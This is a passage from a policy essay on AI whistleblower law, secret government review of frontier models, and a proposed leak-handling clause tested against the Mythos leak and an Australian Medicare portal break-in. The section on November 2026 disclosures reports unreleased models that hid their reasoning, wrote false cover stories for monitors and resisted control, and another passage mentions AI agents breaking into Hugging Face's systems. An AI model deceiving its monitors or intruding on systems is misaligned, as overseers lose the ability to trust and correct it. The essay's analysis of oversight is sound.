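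| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Workers on EU contracts who report breaches, and some who go public | Staff on American contracts |
| US securities law | People who report suspected fraud on investors | Dangers that the company has not misrepresented |

Securities law has mattered more at Anthropic since its shares began trading, because employees of listed companies are protected when they report securities fraud to their own managers as well as to the SEC.

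Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a serious danger from AI to the federal government or to their managers, even if no law had been broken, and employment contracts could not waive that protection. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which De Mooy describes, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents that companies report to it. It would not inform Congress of incidents that companies did not report.

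### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. The agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

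Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that the clause embarrassed him. The company then released former employees from the promise unless it bound both sides. But the clause could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it, because departing employees couldn't be sure that it wouldn't. It also meant that when a former safety researcher stayed silent, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them.

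In July 2024, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to regulators. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures. If the whistleblowers were right, terms that a company might defend as protection against leaks also restricted confidential reports to regulators, which give employees an alternative to leaking.

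A month earlier, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They asked for an anonymous way to reach company boards, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. SB 53 adopted part of the request for anonymous reporting, but did not adopt the protection for people who go public.

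### Do precautions against leaks silence warnings?

Short recipient lists, access logs and nondisclosure terms all make leaks less likely, and critics argue that they also discourage legitimate warnings. Suppose managers hide a dangerous result, and each person who knows about it has an independent 5% chance of telling an authority. The chance that at least one of them will is 92% if 50 people know, but 40% if only ten do.

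A short access list also weakens anonymity. SB 53 guarantees risk staff at large developers an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, but if the log shows that ten people opened a file, a manager who reads an unsigned complaint about it has only ten suspects. The same log would help a company find a whistleblower as well as someone who sold a secret.

The usual reply is that a trusted confidential channel gives people less reason to go to the press. It could also make up for informing fewer people. If such a channel raised each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 20%, ten people would produce at least one report 89% of the time, nearly as often as fifty people who distrust the authorities and each have a 5% chance of reporting. The information would stay confidential, so software makers could keep fixing their products before attackers learned of it.

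That depends on the recipient acting on the report. The EU directive's time limits put some pressure on authorities to do so. SB 53 sets a monthly timetable for the company's own channel but none for the attorney general. An employee who hears nothing for half a year may reasonably conclude that nobody read the report, just as nobody read OpenAI's email in Australia for a day and a half.

The office that receives a report may also be part of the problem. An employee who thought that federal reviewers had cleared a dangerous model would find little reassurance in a right to report it to the same administration. De Mooy proposes that if a reviewing office fails to report as it should, someone should have a duty to tell an inspector general or Congress. The option of going to the press also helps, because an official who knows that a complaint may become public has a reason to answer it. The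 European directive protects public disclosure after the authorities have had a chance to respond.

### What employees disclosed in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release those models safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some people thought training should stop altogether. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious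 the risks were.

In the replies that Mills quotes, the companies did not dispute this account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Formal channels covered only some of this. The models' deception might have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, and the companies' regular summaries to California might have covered the risks from internal use. A safety researcher in California with evidence that a particular model had escaped its controls would probably have been protected in reporting it to the attorney general. A researcher who feared that much smarter models would one day deceive everyone would have had a weaker claim, because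 the law requires a specific danger. It is not illegal for executives to be out of touch. None of these protections for Californian employees covers talking to Axios.

The sources may have tried the official routes first. Nobody outside can tell, because California keeps such reports secret.

The story did little of the damage that people usually fear from a leak, because it described general problems rather than a method an attacker could copy, and parts of it were already public. In August, Anthropic had publicly described an unreleased model that its staff used heavily and that it did not plan to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In September, three of its researchers gave warnings under their own names. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, and wrote that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed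 fear in private (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Another researcher said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026).

Named warnings are easier to judge than anonymous ones. Readers of the November story can't tell how many of the sources worked at the companies, or whether "many employees" means a tenth of the staff or most of it. But the named researchers mostly gave opinions, which need no legal protection from trade-secret claims, while the anonymous sources described what had happened in internal tests. The public learned from the anonymous sources that the companies might stop releasing their best models. Duties that begin at release would then never apply to those models.

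### Notice that nobody outside can check

Confidential notice may fail the public even if it never leaks. A developer can tell customers that its model has been through a government review, and officials can say that they are keeping watch, but nobody else can find out how thorough the review was. De Mooy suggests that companies might join a voluntary scheme so that they can say their models were reviewed. Companies and officials would then benefit from a review whether or not it made anyone safer.

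California's SB 53 tries to limit this problem by making developers' frameworks and release reports public while exempting incident reports, internal-use summaries and protected employee reports from public-records requests. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports and employee reports with legislators, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

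That summary may contain little detail. Only a few companies train such models, so if the state received two reports in a year, it could hardly describe them without revealing who sent them. It could still publish how many reports arrived and how many were late, which would show whether companies were meeting the deadlines.

#### The lawsuit over the White House framework

The White House has kept the rules secret. On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the framework for reviewing models before release. It also asked who was taking part and under what legal authority. It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies left out of the programme can't learn why. The group said it was not asking for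 the classified tests that decide which models are covered. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sees further reason for suspicion because the administration has retaliated against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology.

The government's explanation for the secrecy has changed. In August an unnamed White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited a law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of presidential advice. The national security exemption applies only to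 classified material, which is hard to reconcile with the August remark unless someone classified the framework later.

The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 of the records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model early. The government said it had drawn up the partner lists from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

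The case for secrecy is stronger for the partner lists than for the framework. Thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to work out where to look for a powerful model. The framework is a set of rules, and Axios had described much of it on the day officials briefed the companies. Keeping the text secret therefore mainly stopped outsiders from checking that description. De Mooy points out that the US government has long published the technical thresholds in its export controls, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

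#### Complaints from smaller companies

Smaller developers object that their largest competitors know the rules and they don't. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that they worry customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Companies that publish their models' weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. Accounts differ on how far officials excluded smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that several attended the August meeting, but a source told Nolan that only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed the framework.

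On 9 September, more than two dozen groups from the left and the right sent President Trump a letter asking him to publish the rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could let those companies shape regulation in their own favour.

Companies that build products on other firms' models have a similar complaint. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, a small business that makes software for trial lawyers. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), sworn evidence for Protect Democracy's case, he describes losing Fable 5 without warning on 12 June, with four large projects under way. Access returned after 18 days, but he never learned why the government had cut it off or how it had chosen the organisations that got Mythos 5 back sooner.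 He has since had to consider moving engineers from product development to building backup systems, without knowing whether another shutdown is likely. Rothrock is not neutral, since he had sued the government in June, but he doesn't oppose government reviews of powerful models. He wants to read the criteria, which would show what might trigger a shutdown without revealing anything about an unreleased model.

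## Rules for what happens after a leak

Before sending their letter, the managers with the hospital software model could add a leak clause, a page setting out what they and the regulator will do if the news gets out before 31 May. A similar clause requires a listed European company to publish delayed news once the company can no longer keep it secret.

A government can have both a leak clause and a penalty for leaking. The penalty may deter officials from talking, but it requires someone to find the leaker, and it doesn't set out what to do once the story appears. A leak clause applies no matter who was responsible, even if the leak was an accident.

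### What a clause has to settle

The first decision is how precise a rumour must be to trigger the clause. "The company is working on something big" is too vague. "The company will launch a model on 31 May" is precise, but attackers can't use it, so the company could confirm only that the model exists. "The company's model can break into hospitals" needs an answer the same day.

A question from a well-informed reporter should also trigger a leak clause, because it may give the company several hours to prepare. According to Fortune, OpenAI confirmed the German wiki episode only after Reuters had reported it. If Reuters' questions had triggered such a clause, OpenAI would have had to start warning those affected before the story appeared.

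The company also needs a *holding statement*, a short text that it drafts before giving notice and publishes if the news leaks. It might need separate versions for leaks of the model's existence and of its test results. It should keep a list of people to phone with the statement, because it won't have time to look up forty hospitals' security teams after a reporter calls.

Some details should stay confidential even after a leak. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that the files Anthropic exposed in March 2026 included the draft about Claude Mythos, plans for a private retreat for European chief executives, and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The public had good reason to want an explanation of the draft, but it had no claim to the retreat plans or the image.

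Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a set of ideas for legislation, contains a rule that would work here. Developers could redact trade secrets and anything that would seriously compromise public safety or a model's security, but they would have to identify each omission and briefly justify it.

Finally, the clause has to say whether government testing continues after a leak. Otherwise, a developer could argue that the review has lost its purpose, and officials could use the leak as a reason to prolong the review.

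### What existing AI rules provide

Published AI rules protect confidential information but include little about what to do if it leaks. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act has no clause on leaks. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but assigns neither the state nor the developer any duty if a report leaks. The American order of June 2026 leaves confidentiality to a framework that the White House has kept secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers leaks. Anthropic's proposal has no confidential stage before publication and no clause on leaks.

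In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to exchange information on weaknesses in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The document describes no procedure for a leak.

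OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers incident response (OpenAI, 2026), but that usually means containing a harmful event and recovering from it, rather than handling news that leaked early. The company's later framework for reporting misalignment comes closer to addressing leaks because it allows an initial notice before an investigation ends.

The nearest equivalents come from software security. Linux distributions must tell one another about a leak immediately, and the people handling the Dirty Frag flaws had agreed in advance what to do if an outsider published an attack. O'Brien and colleagues proposed that recipients of voluntary reports should tell the coordinator about any breach, but did not propose telling the public.

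### An illustrative clause

The example below is invented, and its time limits are guesses that a regulator and a developer would need to test in a rehearsal.

1. This clause starts when a news report, a reporter's question or an exposed file contains accurate confidential details that an outsider could hardly have guessed. If the two sides disagree about whether it has started, the regulator decides.
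2. Whoever notices the leak phones the other side's duty contact within one hour. The developer closes any system that is still exposing information.
3. The developer warns organisations that the leak puts at risk and tells them how to protect themselves. It does so before the story appears if there is time.
4. The developer publishes its holding statement within one hour of the first public report. The statement confirms or corrects what has leaked, lists what the developer doesn't yet know and gives the date of the next update.
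5. Neither side confirms attack methods, unpatched flaws, security arrangements or private details about individuals. The statement names the kind of information it omits and the reason. If even a confirmation would endanger lives, the regulator may allow up to 72 hours of silence.
6. Testing continues. The developer does not bring its release forward, and the regulator does not extend its review, because of the leak alone.
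7. The regulator does not penalise a developer for a leak that the developer did not cause. The developer remains liable for any misconduct that the leak reveals.
8. The developer publishes a fuller account within seven days.

The fourth rule lets the company wait until the story appears before publishing. If companies always published as soon as a reporter asked for comment, reporters would lose their exclusives and stop asking, and companies would lose the hours of warning those requests give them. If the scheme is voluntary, the sixth rule is only a promise, since a developer can usually leave. A contract or a law could make it binding.

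### The Mythos leak under the clause

Fortune told Anthropic about the exposed files on Thursday 26 March and published its two stories at 10:25 and 10:27 that night, US Eastern time. Fortune did not say what time it first contacted the company, so this replay assumes 6 p.m. The replay also assumes that Anthropic had agreed to the clause with its early testers and a government agency.

| Time | What happened | What the clause would have changed |
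|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 6 p.m. (assumed) | Fortune contacts Anthropic, which closes access to the files | The clause starts |
| By 7 p.m. | Anthropic deals with Fortune's questions | It has also phoned the agency |
| 7 to 10 p.m. | The same | Early testers hear about the leak from Anthropic |
| 10:25 p.m. | Fortune's first story appears, with comments from Anthropic | No change |
| By 11:25 p.m. | The public relies on Fortune's account | Anthropic has published its own statement |
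| Friday | Shares in cybersecurity companies fall | They probably still fall |
| 2 April | The public is waiting for a full account | A fuller account is due |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the model card and gives selected defenders access | No change |

Anthropic's actual response already met much of the clause, but it didn't make clear whether the company stood by the draft's warning of a coming wave of models whose attacks would far outpace defenders. Nolan reports that Anthropic described the files only as "early drafts of content considered for publication". The fourth rule would have required the company to confirm or correct the warning that night, and a hospital's security chief could have acted on the answer.

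The clause couldn't have recalled the draft or stopped investors from selling. It also wouldn't have protected Anthropic from a penalty, since the company had caused the leak itself. And it wouldn't have prevented the accidental publication of Claude Code's source code, which Nolan reported five days later.

### The Medicare notification under the clause

Nothing about the Medicare break-in leaked before the Australian prime minister announced it, so the clause would not have been triggered. The case is a better test of the contact list that the clause needs. OpenAI and Australia could have agreed, for example, that a developer must keep phoning named duty officers at the affected agency and the Australian Signals Directorate until someone answers.

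| Time after OpenAI's email of 2:42 a.m. on 10 September | What happened | What the contact list would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The email lands in a public inbox | Two duty officers get a phone call |
| 1 hour | Nobody has read the email | An officer has acknowledged the warning, or OpenAI is trying the next name |
| 6 hours | The same | Staff can take the page offline and question OpenAI as they start work |
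| 35½ hours | Staff find the email | They have had a day and a half to work on the flaw |
| 5 days | Services Australia tells the Directorate | The Directorate has known from the first morning |
| 12 days | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | It asked on the first day |
| 14 days | The prime minister makes the break-in public | He could have done so once the agency had fixed the flaw |

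A phone call would also have been safer than the email. Bot Mutiny reports that the email named an affected page, and Information Age quotes the email's explanation that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. Anyone who got hold of the email that morning would have known where to attack and roughly how. OpenAI could have given the page's address by phone and sent the method through a secure channel.

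Suppose a reporter had called on 19 September, when the prime minister's office had just heard and nobody at Services Australia had yet contacted OpenAI. With a clause on leaks, the government and the company could have published matching statements within an hour of the story, instead of each having to guess what the other was about to announce. The most useful thing to say would have been that the portal is separate from the systems handling Medicare claims, payments and personal information. The government said this later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*.

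The statement might still have repeated the mistaken reassurance that OpenAI's email gave about credentials. The clause requires the developer to list what it doesn't yet know, which helps only with gaps the developer is aware of.

Neither the clause nor the contact list would have shortened the 83 days between the break-in and the email. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. An agreed contact list would be an easy first step.

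### Measures that support the clause

A leak clause reduces the harm from a leak but not the chance of one. Other measures are needed to make leaks less likely, and each affects a different part of the risk.

| Measure | What it reduces | Its cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer recipients | Leaks by recipients | Fewer people can test or prepare |
| Shorter notice | Leaks by recipients, and by staff too if the launch comes sooner | Less time to fix anything |
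| Separating a model's existence from technical detail | The harm when only one of them leaks | A hint may be enough for a skilled attacker |
| Telling affected parties at the same time | The harm of learning from the press | More recipients |
| Named contacts on duty at all hours | Delay after a notice or a leak | Staff costs |
| No penalty for a developer that others leak against | The fear that makes companies avoid notice | It may protect a careless developer |

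After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face first disclosed the attack without identifying OpenAI as the source, and OpenAI's part became public the following week, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Users learned early that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, so they could change their passwords without knowing who was responsible.

Telling affected parties at the same time conflicts with keeping the early-notice list short. If the regulator has ten testers and the company adds one duty contact at each of five software makers for 14 days, the risk of a leak rises by just over one percentage point at the illustrative rate. That seems worth accepting for two weeks of repairs. Adding a contact at each of 500 hospitals for the same period would create a 75% chance that at least one of them leaks. Hospitals should therefore be called after a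 leak, but mostly not given early notice.

The contacts need to be reachable and have the authority to act. The Frontier Model Forum recommends designated staff, tested procedures for escalating problems, and relationships established before an emergency. It also points out that a system for receiving reports doesn't give an agency the capacity to act on them. Services Australia's inbox is an example of this problem.

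The forum also supports the case for the no-penalty rule, arguing that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. Its members would benefit from leniency, so this isn't neutral advice, but fear of these consequences would still discourage sharing. The protection should cover only the leak. If a leaked letter shows that the company hid a dangerous test result, the regulator should be free to act on it.

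In the earlier example, notifying 50 people scored −23 and announcing on 1 May scored −20. Notice would become the better choice if the clause cut the harm of a leak from 100 units to below 93. But for managers who count only a tenth of the benefit of notice, the harm would have to fall below 49. A holding statement alone is unlikely to halve the damage to a company, so it may still take a legal duty to get self-interested managers to give notice.

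### Could someone exploit the clause?

A developer tired of waiting might leak its own model to end a government review. The sixth rule removes the main reward for this by keeping the testing and the release date as they were. An official who wants a longer review also gains nothing by leaking. But a developer could still leak for publicity, since news that its model is too dangerous to release may attract customers, and no leak clause can remove that motive. Access logs could help trace the leak if the source was an official, but they would rarely show that a company's own executive had approved a call to a reporter.

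If any accurate rumour triggered the clause, rivals could spread guesses and see which ones the company confirmed. With ten specific guesses, each with a 10% chance of being right, there is a 65% chance that at least one is. The first rule therefore also requires details that an outsider could hardly have guessed, such as a passage from a document. The company would answer everything else with "no comment", including false rumours. This requirement makes the clause slower to take effect when a real leak spreads by word of mouth and the reporter has no documents. The regulator can settle doubtful cases, as the Takeover Panel does for British bids, though it may have only minutes to decide.

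A confirmation can also give attackers information they lacked, as the hints about PHP's flaws may have done. A holding statement can name a broad category of software and focus on defensive steps, but attackers can learn which system to examine from advice like "disconnect your scheduling system". The 72 hours of silence allow time for emergency repairs, but if companies normally confirm accurate stories within an hour, people will soon take silence as a sign that a story is true and dangerous. There is no good solution for a flaw that takes weeks to fix and is easy to find once someone knows where to look.

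The hardest objection to dismiss is that the clause makes leaking more attractive. A reporter is more likely to run a story that the company will have to confirm, and an employee who wants the public to know can count on an official response. The clause also makes it more profitable to trade on a leak. Suppose a prediction market contract that pays one dollar if a secret model exists trades at 30 cents, a rumour raises the price to 50 cents, and a confirmation raises it to nearly a dollar. Someone who buys before leaking the news would make 20 cents per contract without the clause and almost 70 cents with it.

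The clause confirms only what has already leaked and need not give the release date, which is what most of these traders bet on, so the extra reward is limited but not eliminated. Whether the clause is still worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents. If it halves the harm of a leak in the example with 50 recipients, it leaves everyone better off on average unless it raises the chance of a leak from 45% to more than 70%. If it cuts the harm by only a tenth, a rise to 49% cancels the benefit. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, so a regulator would do well to try the clause first with a handful of recipients, where even doubling each person's leak rate would add only a few percentage points to the chance of a leak.
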